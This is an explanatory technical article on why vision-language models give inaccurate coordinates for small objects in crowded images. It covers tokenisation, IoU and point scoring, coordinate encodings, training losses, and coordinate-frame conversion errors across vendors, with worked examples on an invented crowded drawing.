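# Why vision-language models give wrong coordinates for small objects in crowded images, and how drawing the predicted box checks them

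## What it means to locate an object in an image, and how the answer is scored

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People mostly use these models to describe pictures or answer questions about them, but they can also ask where an object is. The model then gives the coordinates of a point on the object or of the corners of a rectangle around it. Researchers call this visual grounding. A robot gripper needs these coordinates to reach for a cup, and a program needs them to crop the part of a photograph it should enlarge.

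*Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models get more than nine in ten of these questions right on RefCOCO, a standard test built from everyday photographs. Crowded pictures are much harder. An extreme case is the wimmelbild (German for "teeming picture"), a drawn scene packed with dozens of people and small events, common in children's books. The blog post *How well can LLMs see?* tested three models from late 2024 on fifty such drawings. The models could often describe correctly where an object was, yet give coordinates for a completely different place.

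In an invented picture of this kind, 3840 pixels wide and 2160 high, a man towards the lower left waves a white flag. Coordinates are measured in pixels from the top-left corner, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downward. The man's rectangle runs from (600, 1500) to (640, 1560). It is 40 pixels wide and 60 high and covers about 0.03% of the picture. The smallest objects in the fifty drawings covered about 0.1%.

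### From pixels to tokens, and from tokens to numbers

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). An image must also be turned into a sequence of vectors before the model can use it. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can process an image as a sequence of small square patches. Most vision-language models still begin by dividing the image into patches.

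*ResVision* (2026) describes how one current model, Qwen3.8, turns an image into tokens. The model first cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each into a vector. A vision encoder then processes all the patches together, so that each vector also contains information from the rest of the image. Finally, a small network merges every 2×2 block of patches into one vector, called a visual token, which represents a square of 32×32 pixels. The merging step also projects the vector to the length that the language model uses internally, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains for an earlier model in the family. Visual tokens and word tokens can then be combined in one sequence.

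The size of the square varies by model. OpenAI documents 32×32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives 28×28 for Claude. Some models have no separate vision encoder. Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified, for example, passes lightly processed patches to the language model, with one visual token for each 48×48 square, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026).

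With 32-pixel squares and no shrinking, the invented picture becomes 120 columns by 68 rows, or 8,160 visual tokens. The rectangle around the man with the flag overlaps six of these squares. One lies entirely inside the rectangle, and the other five also contain some of his surroundings.

The answer comes out one token at a time. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives the general form. With v for the visual tokens and t₁, t₂, … for the text tokens, the model defines

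p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | v, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | v, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. It produces the coordinate "600" the same way it produces the word "flag". Specialised object detectors, by contrast, have an output stage that only produces boxes and labels. *FindIt* (2026) points out that in a general vision-language model, no explicit pixel-by-pixel objective enforces the location. The model has to infer it from what it has learned about how images and text go together.

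### Points, boxes and the phrases that ask for them

The simplest way to locate an object is to give one point (x, y) anywhere on it. A bounding box, which is an upright rectangle around the object, is stricter because all four sides have to be in the right place. The same box can also be written in different ways. The man's box is (600, 1500, 640, 1560) as two corners, (600, 1500, 40, 60) as a corner with width and height, and (620, 1530, 40, 60) as a centre with width and height. All three have four numbers, and a reader who assumes the wrong convention will draw a different rectangle.

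A referring expression is a phrase that picks out one object in an image, such as "the man waving a white flag". Distractors are usually what makes an expression hard to follow. Dong and colleagues use that word for other objects in the target's category, here the other men in the street. For crowded pictures, a slightly wider definition is more useful, in which a distractor is any object that resembles the target and can be mistaken for it. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked in the wimmelbild test to find a telescope in drawings that had none, its occasional false finds tended to be cameras or binoculars, which belong to other categories.

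### Scoring a box

The usual score for a box is intersection over union, or IoU. Rezatofighi, Tsoi and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Intersection over Union*, call it the most popular measure in object-detection benchmarks. For a predicted box A and a true box B,

IoU = area of A ∩ B / area of A ∪ B

where the area of the union equals area A + area B − the area of the intersection. A perfect match scores 1 and two boxes that do not touch score 0.

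Suppose a model predicts a box for the man with corners at (610, 1510) and (650, 1570), which is 10 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too far down. The predicted and correct boxes overlap by 30×50 = 1,500 square pixels. Each box has an area of 2,400 square pixels, so the union is 2,400 + 2,400 − 1,500 = 3,300, and the IoU is 1,500 / 3,300 = 0.45.

Benchmarks commonly turn IoU into a pass mark. Acc@0.5 is the share of answers whose box reaches an IoU of at least 0.5:

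Acc@0.5 = number of answers with IoU ≥ 0.5 / number of answers

The shifted box fails, but a box with the same shift in pixels would pass easily on an object of 400×600 pixels. The overlap would be 390×590 = 230,100 pixels and the union 249,900, so the IoU would be 0.92.

IoU is scale-invariant, so enlarging both boxes tenfold doesn't change the score. This works well when errors grow in proportion to the object, but it puts small objects at a disadvantage if errors have some minimum size in pixels. Even a ten-pixel error is only about a third of the side of a 32-pixel visual token. The table gives the largest whole-pixel shift, right and down by the same amount, that still passes at different thresholds.

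| IoU needed to pass | 40×60 target | 400×600 target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 pixels | 87 pixels |
| 0.6 | 6 pixels | 64 pixels |
| 0.75 | 3 pixels | 35 pixels |
| 0.9 | 1 pixel | 12 pixels |

*A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same comparison on still smaller boxes. Shifting a 6×6 box diagonally by one pixel lowers the IoU to 0.53, and shifting it by four pixels lowers it to 0.06. For a 36×36 box, the same shifts lower the IoU to 0.90 and 0.65.

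The threshold is a convention, and changing it changes scores a lot. *CrossProjection* (2026), a benchmark of architectural drawings, requires 0.60. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 68.0% at a threshold of 0.5, 55.6% at 0.75 and 34.2% at 0.9, so about half of the boxes that passed at the usual 0.5 would have failed at 0.9.

IoU has a blind spot too. It is 0 for every box that misses the target, whether by a pixel or by the width of the picture. Rezatofighi and colleagues proposed generalised IoU (GIoU) as a repair, and their project page, Stanford's *Generalized Intersection over Union*, gives the calculation. Let C be the smallest upright rectangle that encloses both boxes. Then

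GIoU = IoU − (area of C − area of A ∪ B) / area of C

GIoU runs from −1 to 1 and falls as the empty space between the boxes grows. If the model boxes a neighbour of the same size, from (660, 1500) to (700, 1560), C measures 100×60 and GIoU is −0.2. If it boxes a figure near the top right of the picture, from (3000, 300) to (3040, 360), GIoU is −0.998. IoU is 0 in both cases.

### Scoring a point

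For a point the test is whether it falls inside the target. *PointArena* (2025) writes this with a mask M, a grid as large as the image that holds 1 at every pixel of the object and 0 elsewhere:

the point (x, y) is correct if M[y, x] = 1

*PointArena* also requires the number of points to equal the number of targets, so a model cannot pass by scattering points over the crowd. Other benchmarks guard against this with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of points that are correct) and recall (the share of targets found). Under the rule in *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), each target can earn credit for only one point, and the target's box is used where no mask exists. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) generated its masks from the true boxes with a segmentation program instead of drawing them by hand, so the reference answer near an object's edge is partly an estimate.

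Point scores also fall on difficult pictures. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, *GroundingPI* (2026) reports an F1 of 84.79 out of 100 for its own model and 82.17 for GPT-6 Astra. On VisDrone, a collection of pictures taken from drones, its model's score drops to 67.47. These figures measure whether the points are correct, not how well a model draws the edges of a box.

The same answer can pass when scored as a point and fail when scored as a box. The shifted box fails, but its centre, (630, 1540), passes because it lies inside the man's true box. A 200×300-pixel box centred exactly on the man would also pass as a point, but its IoU is even lower, at 0.04.

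A perfect box can also have a centre that misses the object. A man with his arms outstretched leaves much of his box empty, so its centre can land on the wall behind him. *PinGround* (2026) found that objects filling less than 40% of their box accounted for 18% of the matched objects on COCO, but 58% of the cases where the box centre fell outside the object. Chairs and dining tables were typical examples.

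The right score depends on how the box will be used. A ten-pixel shift doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which man is meant, but a program that crops the box to read a badge on the man's left sleeve may cut the sleeve off.

### Four kinds of error

A failing score does not show what went wrong. Four kinds of error need separate names because each has its own causes and remedy.

- A frame error is a position that is right in one coordinate frame (the origin, axis order, units and image size in which a coordinate is meant) but is read in another. Recent Claude models shrink the invented picture to 2576×1449 pixels and give positions in the small copy, where the man's box runs from about (403, 1006) to (429, 1047). Drawn on the full-size picture, those numbers mark a spot some 200 pixels to his left and 500 above him.
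- A loose box is on the right object but shifted or the wrong size. The rectangle cuts off the man's raised arm and takes in a strip of pavement on his other side.
- A wrong-object error is a box on a different object from the one asked for. The rectangle fits neatly around a man three places along who is holding a white umbrella.
- An empty box lies on background, or answers a request for an object that the image does not contain. Asked for the telescope, the model draws a rectangle around a bare stretch of roof.

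Many benchmarks miss empty boxes of the second sort, because IoU needs a true box to compare with and the classic tests always supply exactly one. *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) therefore includes expressions that match several objects or none. The gap matters because models do make this error. In the telescope test, GPT-4o reported a telescope in 96% of the fifty drawings, Claude 3.6 Sonnet in 30% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 12%. All three models are two years old, so these figures are better evidence of the kind of error than of how often it happens now.

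GIoU does not rank the four by seriousness either. The frame error above scores about −0.97, although one multiplication would fix it completely. The box on the man's immediate neighbour marks the wrong man but scores higher, at −0.2.

In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 1,200 referring expressions for COCO photographs. They counted any box with an IoU below 0.5 as an error, and any below 0.1 as a wrong-object error. Wrong-object errors made up 27.8% to 48.3% of all errors, depending on the model. Of the wrong-object boxes, 72.6% covered another object that the annotators had marked. The rest may include boxes containing no object and boxes on unmarked objects, which the IoU threshold does not distinguish.

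The 0.1 cut-off suits photographs with fairly large objects but works badly for the man with the flag. A diagonal shift of 27 pixels, less than the side of one visual token, brings the IoU of his box below 0.1. A box that was only loose would then be counted as a wrong-object error, although in a dense enough crowd it might really have landed on somebody else.

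## How a model writes a position in numbers

All four kinds of error appear in the coordinates a model outputs. Models produce these coordinates in different ways, and the method limits how precise a box can be and affects what the model can learn in training.

### Five ways to state a box

In *Pix2seq*, Chen, Saxena and colleagues (2021) treated object detection as a writing task. They argued that a network that can already identify and locate objects only needs to learn to output that information. They divided each axis into equal bins, gave each bin its own token, and trained the network to write five tokens per object, four for the edges of the box and one for the class. On COCO, the network reached an average precision (a score that combines several IoU thresholds) of 43.0, compared with 42.0 for two specialised detectors with a similar image encoder.

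Vision-language models began writing positions in their output in 2023. According to the review of earlier work in *LOCUS* (Talha, 2026), Shikra wrote coordinates as ordinary numbers in its text and Kosmos-2 used special location tokens. Both forms are still in use. The Qwen models write ordinary numbers, while *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) added 1,025 location tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for each whole number from −512 to 512.

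Ordinary digits need no new vocabulary, but they make the answer long. Talha counted an average of 18.46 tokens for four coordinates and their punctuation, where four location tokens would do. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which the model writes each coordinate as three digits, and each digit token also encodes its axis and decimal place. This requires 60 token types (2 axes × 3 places × 10 digits), and a box takes 12 tokens.

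Other designs don't use digits. In *PhysMoE*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a model for robots that represents a whole point (x, y) as one token with continuous values. A small network computes x and y from the model's internal vector. The model then turns the point back into a vector for later steps by interpolating in the vision encoder's table of position vectors, so written positions and image patches share one coordinate system.

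*Jag* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as Hi-Token, removes the step of writing out coordinates. A regression head, a small network that outputs numbers directly, takes the model's vector for the last input token and returns the box's centre, width and height together.

Models that write coordinates as whole numbers often use a grid from 0 to 1000, where 1000 stands for the full width or height of the image (vendors differ, as the next section explains). On that grid, the corners of the box around the man with the flag are (156, 694) and (166, 722). The table shows his box in each form.

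| Form | The man's box | Tokens for the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 156, 694, 166, 722 as text | about 18 with punctuation |
| Location tokens | one token each for 156, 694, 166 and 722 | 4 |
| Digits with axis and place | x-hundreds-1, x-tens-5, x-ones-6, y-hundreds-6 and so on | 12 |
| Continuous point tokens | (0.1563, 0.6944) and (0.1667, 0.7222) | 2 |
| Regression head | centre (0.1615, 0.7083), width 0.0104, height 0.0278 | 0 |

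### Rounding on the 0–1000 grid

A position on the grid is the pixel position divided by the image's width or height, then multiplied by 1000. This puts the man's top-left corner at (156.25, 694.44) and his bottom-right corner at (166.67, 722.22). Dropping the decimals leaves (156, 694) and (166, 722).

One step on this grid is 3.84 pixels across and 2.16 pixels down, so the man is about ten steps wide. Converted back to pixels, his box runs from (599.04, 1499.04) to (637.44, 1559.52). Its IoU with the true box is 0.89, even if the model makes no mistake. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead changes the right edge from 166 to 167 and raises the IoU to 0.92.

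The loss in IoU depends on the object's position in the picture. For a 40×60 target in this picture, rounding to the nearest step lowers the IoU to about 0.92 at worst, and dropping the decimals lowers it to about 0.81 at worst. Neither error matters at an IoU threshold of 0.5. At 0.9, a model that located the man perfectly but dropped the decimals would fail on him.

Chen and colleagues found that 500 bins were enough for images 640 pixels long, or about 1.3 pixels per bin. They expected no significant rounding error as long as there were as many bins as pixels along the longest side. With 1000 bins, an image 3840 pixels wide has about 3.8 pixels per bin, three times as many.

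The last digit of a coordinate is often unstable. Talha reran a model on the same questions with two images per batch instead of one, and 48.9% of the boxes changed, even though the model always picked its most probable token. Almost all the changes were two grid steps on one coordinate, where two digits had nearly equal probabilities and tiny differences in arithmetic precision determined which one the model picked. A two-step error on the man's left edge is 7.7 pixels, which lowers the IoU of an otherwise perfect box to about 0.8.

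These errors make a box loose. They can't put it on another person, since even the neighbour's box starts 60 pixels away.

### Sixty token types or a thousand

A model with 1,000 location tokens has to learn each one separately. The tokens for 323 and 324 are unrelated at the start of training, although the positions are neighbours. In the 80,000 training examples that Zhu and colleagues used for Hi-Token, 985 of the 1,000 location tokens appeared fewer than 1,000 times each, while each of the 60 Hi-Token types appeared more than 10,000 times.

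They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on those examples once with each vocabulary. On RefCOCO, 79.0% of the Hi-Token boxes reached an IoU of 0.5, against 64.1% with location tokens. At an IoU of 0.95, the figures were 31.7% and 23.0%. Extra tuning raised the location-token version to 74.0% at 0.5 and 26.3% at 0.95. Hi-Token's gain at 0.95 was 9.0 points on Qwen3-VL-2B but 2.6 on Qwen3-VL-4B.

This shows that a small shared vocabulary is easier to learn from limited data. It is still unclear whether it beats ordinary digits. The base model already splits a three-digit number into three digit tokens, and the experiment has no version fine-tuned to write plain digits, so it doesn't test the axis and place labels on their own. The difference may also shrink with enough data. Rex-Omni, a location-token model trained on 22 million examples, reached 31.1% at 0.95 in the same paper.

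That paper's comparisons with outside models deserve less weight because its scores for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-3B are inconsistent. One result gives 60.2% at an IoU of 0.5, but the paper's breakdown of IoU scores implies 79.6%. Talha lists published figures of 84.0% to 91.7% for the same model, depending on the RefCOCO split.

Hi-Token also did badly on large pictures. On one group of photographs in Ref-L4, a benchmark with longer expressions and more varied objects, Talha found that its Acc@0.5 fell from 40.6% for images under half a megapixel to 1.9% for those above four megapixels. The other models stayed within ten points of their small-image scores. Hi-Token's reward training capped images at about 0.4 megapixels, which may explain the drop. The invented picture, at 8.3 megapixels, would fall in the largest size range.

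### Why standard training ignores distance

Standard training gives the model the correct answer one token at a time and penalises it at each token with the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln p(correct token)

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. Suppose the correct left edge is 156, and the model gives the first digit, "1", a probability of 0.1 and "2" a probability of 0.9. The loss at that digit is 2.30. If the model instead gets the first two digits right but gives "6" a probability of 0.1 and "7" a probability of 0.9, the loss at the last digit is also 2.30. But writing 157 moves the left edge of the man's box by 3.84 pixels, while writing 256 moves it by 384. If the right edge also moves, from 166 to 266, the whole box lands almost ten times the man's width away from him.

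The loss also doesn't depend on how far the predicted digit is from the correct one. Predicting a "9" in the hundreds place gives the same loss as predicting a "2" if the correct digit had the same probability in both cases. The problem is worse with location tokens, because a token for the next position counts as just as wrong as one for the far side of the picture. Chen and colleagues gave every token the same weight, though they noted that tokens could be weighted by type or by the size of the object.

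### Putting distance back into training

The most direct remedy is to charge more for the digits that matter more. *PanoGrounder* (2025), which locates objects in panoramic views of 3D scenes, adds a second loss for each digit:

extra loss = w × Σ P(d) × |d − correct digit|

The sum runs over the ten digits, P(d) is the probability the model gives each digit, and w can be 100 for hundreds, 10 for tens and 1 for ones. In the example above, the penalty is now 90 for the wrong hundreds digit and 0.9 for the wrong ones digit.

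Penalizing each digit separately works poorly near round numbers. If the correct value is 699 and the model predicts 700, it is off by one, but the wrong hundreds digit is penalized as a 100-step error. Models may be less accurate near round numbers in general. Zhu and colleagues found that 30.8% of Hi-Token boxes with coordinates near a multiple of 100 reached an IoU of 0.95, compared with 33.2% of boxes with coordinates away from round numbers. The boxes near multiples of 100 include some at the edge of the image, so the digits may not be the only cause.

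Ordinary training targets 100% probability on the correct token. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss whose target gives each candidate v a share proportional to exp(−distance/τ), where distance is measured from the correct value and τ controls the spread. With squared distance and τ = 1, a correct digit of 5 gets 56%, while 4 and 6 get 21% each. On the RefCOCO family of tests, this raised Acc@0.5 by 0.5 to 2.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning. But because the recipe ignores a digit's place, applying it to the hundreds digit of 156 would give 21% to "2", even though 256 is 100 away from 156.

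*IoU-PD* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the plain picture to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, which receives the same picture with the correct box drawn in green. A token counts for more in the loss when it has a higher place value, when its coordinate is further off, and when the box as a whole is less accurate. In the paper's worked example, the hundreds digit has two to three times the weight of the ones digit, even though changing it by one moves the coordinate 100 times as far.

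The weighting added little in their tests. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7 was 82.51% for the base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, 85.32% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 86.28% for the copy that received the drawn box. Adding all the weighting raised it to 86.76%, which accounts for about half a point of the total 4.25-point gain.

Reinforcement learning avoids the digits by scoring the finished box. After the ordinary fine-tuning of Hi-Token, Zhu and colleagues had the model write sixteen answers to each question and trained it towards the ones that scored above the group's average. Their reward is

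R = 0.5 × F + IoU + G × (0.5 × T + 2 × B)

F is 1 if the answer has the right format. T rewards each coordinate for being within 50, 10 and 3 grid steps of the correct value, and B adds bonuses at IoUs of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. The gate G is 1 if the IoU exceeds 0.01 and 0 otherwise.

Without the gate, a box on the wrong person in a crowd can still be rewarded for its position. For example, a box that fits the man's immediate neighbour runs from (171, 694) to (182, 722) on the grid. Its top and bottom are exactly right and its sides are 15 and 16 steps off, so T is 0.58 out of 1. With the gate, this box receives only the format reward.

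| Training stage for Hi-Token, on RefCOCO | IoU ≥ 0.5 | IoU ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 31.7% |
| Then reward by IoU alone | 89.0% | 30.3% |
| Then full reward, no gate | 91.9% | 31.3% |
| Then full reward with gate | 93.1% | 33.4% |

Rewarding whole boxes helped far more at an IoU threshold of 0.5 than at 0.95, although one might expect a method meant to teach geometry to help more at 0.95. If all sixteen answers miss the man, they all have an IoU of 0 and get the same reward, so none scores above average and the model learns nothing from that question. This could happen often with a 40-pixel target in a crowd.

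### Predicting the numbers directly

A regression head makes these repairs unnecessary because, from the start, its loss can measure how far the predicted box is from the correct one. Jag's loss is 5 times the summed error in the box's four numbers plus 2 × (1 − GIoU). Jag is also much faster, taking 68 milliseconds per question in Zhu and colleagues' timing, against 606 for the same 0.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write its answer in digits.

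Jag's boxes are less exact, though. On RefCOCO, Jag and its digit-writing counterpart scored nearly the same at an IoU of 0.5, with 91.28% and 90.93%. At 0.9, Jag scored 50.36% and its counterpart 61.03%, and Jag trailed by 10.2 and 13.7 points on the two related test sets. This is probably partly because Jag predicts all the numbers at once, while a model that writes digits can take the left edge into account when it places the right one.

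Talha found the same trade-off within a single model with both a regression head and written coordinates. The head scored 90.01% at 0.5 and 54.87% at 0.9, while the written coordinates scored 89.30% and 59.13%. Talha's system therefore uses the head's box as a draft, converts it to digits, and has the model check all the digits in parallel and correct them until they stop changing. This gives the model's normal written answer in 5.6 passes on average instead of 18.46 steps.

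These heads fail outright on small targets. None of the 30,969 expressions in Jag's tests had a target covering less than 1% of the image. When Talha ran Jag on the Ref-L4 photographs with the smallest targets, at most 1.3% of the image, no box reached an IoU of 0.5. Talha's own head also scored 0%, while an untuned Qwen3-VL-2B that writes digits scored 61.8%. The likely reason is the training data, in which 99% of targets covered more than 4.9% of the image, whereas the man with the flag covers 0.03%. Fine-tuning on this data also made written coordinates less accurate, but it harmed the heads most.

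PhysMoE did better on its own tests, which mostly score points and paths instead of boxes. Its 9-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 out of 100 over nine benchmarks, compared with 64.1 for the model it started from, and answered 8.31 times as many questions per second as the fastest digit-writing model of similar size. But Liu and colleagues trained it on about 12 million examples and did not train a digit-writing model on the same data, so the gain in accuracy could come from the data as easily as from the continuous tokens.

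### When the model has picked the wrong man

All five forms can represent the neighbour's position as exactly as the man's. The neighbour's box shares eight of its twelve digits with the correct box, since only the tens and ones of the two x values differ. Weighting by place value penalizes this error only lightly, because the hundreds digits are all correct.

A purely geometric loss can also be lower for a box around the wrong man than for one around the right man. Jag's loss gives 2.48 for a neat box around the neighbour and 2.68 for a 200×300 box centred on the right man, although a person looking at the second box would see that the model had found him.

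In the Hi-Token tests, fine-tuning with the new encoding made the model draw much tighter boxes around the objects it could already find, but it still failed on about a fifth of the questions. Boxes with an IoU from 0.5 to 0.7 fell from 54.6% to 4.6% of the total, and those at 0.95 or above rose from 1.2% to 31.5%. The share with an IoU below 0.5 was 20.4% for the base model and 20.6% after fine-tuning.

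PhysMoE's results are similarly split. Almost all of its average gain came from two benchmarks that test where to touch or grasp an object, on which its scores rose from 42.9 to 82.2 and from 13.2 to 62.7. On the three that test locating an object or place from a description, its score rose 0.1 points on one and fell 1.5 and 6.8 points on the others.

The location-token version of Hi-Token is a partial exception, because it failed at an IoU of 0.5 more often than the version with shared digits. Evidently, a model that has learned its vocabulary badly can miss objects it would otherwise have found. Once the model can write its numbers reliably, a finer encoding mostly tightens boxes that were already on the right object.

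Reward training cut the share of Hi-Token boxes scoring below 0.5 from 20.6% to 7.1%. Some of those boxes may have moved from the wrong object to the right one, but Zhu and colleagues did not separate wrong-object errors from loose boxes. Models trained directly on box geometry still box the wrong object. When asked for "a black and white airplane behind a red and white airplane", Jag boxed a different airplane, while its untuned base model found the right one.

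## Right position, wrong coordinate frame

A model can give the correct position of the man with the flag and still appear to have missed him. This frame error happens when the program that draws the box reads the coordinates in a different frame from the model's. A sharper picture or a better model won't help, but one change to the conversion corrects every box.

### What the vendors' models return

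The large vendors use different coordinate conventions. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude gives pixel positions in the image it processes, which is smaller than the original whenever the original exceeds the model's limits. Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* describes Gemini's boxes as [y_min, x_min, y_max, x_max], with values scaled to 0–1000. Meta's *Image understanding* gives the same scale for its Muse Spark model, but with x first.

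Most of OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6 Astra concerns the size of the input image. Developers choose a "detail" level, and OpenAI recommends "original" for precise coordinates and small objects. At that level GPT-6 Astra receives the invented picture at full size, because its 8,160 patches are well under the 30,000 limit. At the "high" level the limit is 2,500 patches, which shrinks the picture to about 2104×1184, and the developer has to convert the returned coordinates to match the full-size picture. *Image input token and cost calculator* advises using "high" only when a task needs neither the original resolution nor precise coordinates. OpenAI gives the same advice for models that click on screens.

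OpenAI's most explicit advice on the box format comes from the older *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* (2026), which recommends asking for [x_min, y_min, x_max, y_max] on a grid from 0 to 999. Mistaking this grid for the 0–1000 one moves a point by at most three pixels in the invented picture.

The table shows the man's box as each model would give it if it located him perfectly. Grid values have their decimals dropped.

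| Model | Frame | The man's box |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail, asked for pixels | pixels of the original | 600, 1500, 640, 1560 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for a 0–999 grid | x first | 156, 694, 166, 721 |
| Muse Spark | 0–1000, x first | 156, 694, 166, 722 |
| Gemini | 0–1000, y first | 694, 156, 722, 166 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | pixels of a 2576×1449 copy | 402.5, 1006.3, 429.3, 1046.5 |
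| Older Claude models | pixels of a 1456×819 copy | 227.5, 568.8, 242.7, 591.5 |

Only the first row can go straight onto the original picture.

The frame can also change when a developer switches models. If a request to GPT-5.4 leaves out the detail level, the "high" limits apply and the invented picture shrinks to 2048×1152. The same request to GPT-6 Astra keeps the original size. A program written for GPT-5.4's pixel coordinates would multiply each one by 1.875, and after the switch this would put the man's corner at (1125, 2813), well below the bottom edge of the picture.

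### How Claude resizes a picture

Claude's conversion is the easiest to get wrong because two limits determine the size of the copy. For Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic allows 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 visual tokens. For all other Claude models both numbers are 1,568. An image costs one token for each 28×28 square needed to cover it:

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. On a high-resolution model, the invented picture goes through these steps:

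1. **Edge limit.** The long side of 3840 pixels exceeds 2,576, so the picture shrinks to 2576×1449.
2. **Token limit.** The copy needs 92 columns and 52 rows of squares, or 4,784 tokens. This is exactly the number allowed, so the copy shrinks no further.
3. **Padding.** Claude extends the right and bottom edges to the next multiple of 28. The width is already a multiple, and the height grows from 1449 to 1456, which adds seven empty rows at the bottom. The top-left corner doesn't move.
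4. **Answer.** The man's top-left corner is at 600 × 2576/3840 = 402.5 across and 1500 × 1449/2160 = 1006.25 down.

The conversion back is the same calculation in reverse:

x in the original = x returned × original width / resized width

and likewise for y with the heights. A program that skips this step puts the corner about 198 pixels too far left and 494 too high, and draws the box at 27×40 pixels instead of 40×60.

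On an older model, the edge limit alone would allow a copy of 1568×882, but that copy would need 1,792 tokens, which is over the token limit, so Claude shrinks the picture to 1456×819. Anthropic notes that the token limit sets the size of nearly all photographs and screenshots. It can apply even when both sides are within the edge limit, and Anthropic calls overlooking this the most common cause of misaligned coordinates. For example, a scanned A4 page of 1075×1520 pixels needs 2,145 tokens, so Claude shrinks it to 924×1307.

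A program can therefore rescale the answer and still get the wrong position if it assumes the wrong size for the copy. The next table shows the results of assuming different sizes when an older Claude model has correctly returned (227.5, 568.75) for the man's corner.

| Size the program assumes | Where it puts the corner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1456×819, the correct size | (600, 1500) | none |
| 1456×840, with padding | (600, 1462.5) | 37.5 pixels too high |
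| 1568×882, from the edge limit alone | (557, 1393) | 43 left, 107 up |
| 2576×1449, from the newer models' limits | (339, 848) | 261 left, 652 up |
| 3840×2160, no conversion | (227.5, 569) | 372.5 left, 931 up |

Even the padding mistake lowers the IoU of the man's box to 0.22. The edge-limit mistake lowers it to 0, but on an object that fills most of the picture, from (400, 200) to (3600, 2000), the same mistake would leave an IoU of 0.83. A developer who tests only on large objects could easily miss the edge-limit mistake.

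Anthropic recommends shrinking the image before sending it, so that the developer's copy and Claude's copy are the same size. Developers can also set an option that makes the service reject an image it would otherwise shrink, which helps if someone later switches to a model with lower limits. The error message includes the largest size that fits.

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) says a mismatch between the two image sizes is the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolution. It suggests 1280×720 as a starting size for the Claude 4.6 models. Using that size fixes the coordinate frame but loses detail, because the man would then measure about 13×20 pixels.

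### Swapped axes and misread sizes

Gemini's answer for the man is (694, 156, 722, 166). A program that expects x first takes 694 as the distance from the left and 156 as the distance from the top. It draws his box from (2665, 337) to (2772, 359), towards the upper right of the picture, but he is standing towards the lower left. The box is also the wrong shape for a standing man, at about 107 pixels wide and 22 pixels tall.

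Swapping x and y on the 0–1000 grid reflects every point across the diagonal from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Points on that diagonal don't move, so an object at the centre of the image keeps its position and only its box changes shape. This makes a central object a poor test of the axis order.

A box can also be wrong because the program misreads the last two of its four numbers. If a model returns the corners (600, 1500, 640, 1560) and the program reads them as a corner followed by a width and height, it draws a box 640 pixels wide and 1,560 high. The top-left corner is right, but the box runs off the bottom of the picture. If the model instead returns a corner, width and height as (600, 1500, 40, 60) and the program reads them as two corners, the box stretches back almost to the top-left corner of the picture.

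### Recognising a frame error from several objects

Several misplaced boxes often show what went wrong, which a single one rarely does, because a frame error moves every box by the same rule. Suppose the picture also has a fountain at its centre and a clock near the top right. The table gives the position of one point on each object after four different mistakes. The last mistake is cropping 200 pixels off the left side before sending the picture and not adding 200 back to the x coordinates the model returns.

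| Object | True position | Claude's pixels, not scaled back | Axes swapped | 0–1000 values drawn as pixels | Crop not added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (600, 1500) | (403, 1006) | (2667, 338) | (156, 694) | (400, 1500) |
| Fountain | (1920, 1080) | (1288, 725) | (1920, 1080) | (500, 500) | (1720, 1080) |
| Clock | (3000, 300) | (2013, 201) | (533, 1688) | (781, 139) | (2800, 300) |

Without the scaling, each object's box moves a third of the way towards the top-left corner. The box for the man, near the left edge, moves mostly upwards, and the one for the clock, near the top, moves mostly left. Somebody who checked only one box could mistake this for the shift caused by a forgotten crop, which is the same for every object. If grid values are drawn as pixels, all the boxes land in a 1000×1000-pixel square in the top-left corner.

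These patterns can be checked with a simple calculation. If the axes are in the right order, the drawn position depends on the true one as

drawn x = a × true x + b

and y follows the same form with its own a and b. Two objects whose positions are known give a and b, and a third tests the result. With the unscaled Claude answers, the man and the clock give a = (2012.5 − 402.5) / (3000 − 600) = 0.671 and b = 0. That is 2576/3840, the ratio between the two image widths. A crop gives a = 1 and a b that isn't zero. If the drawn x follows the true y instead, the axes are swapped.

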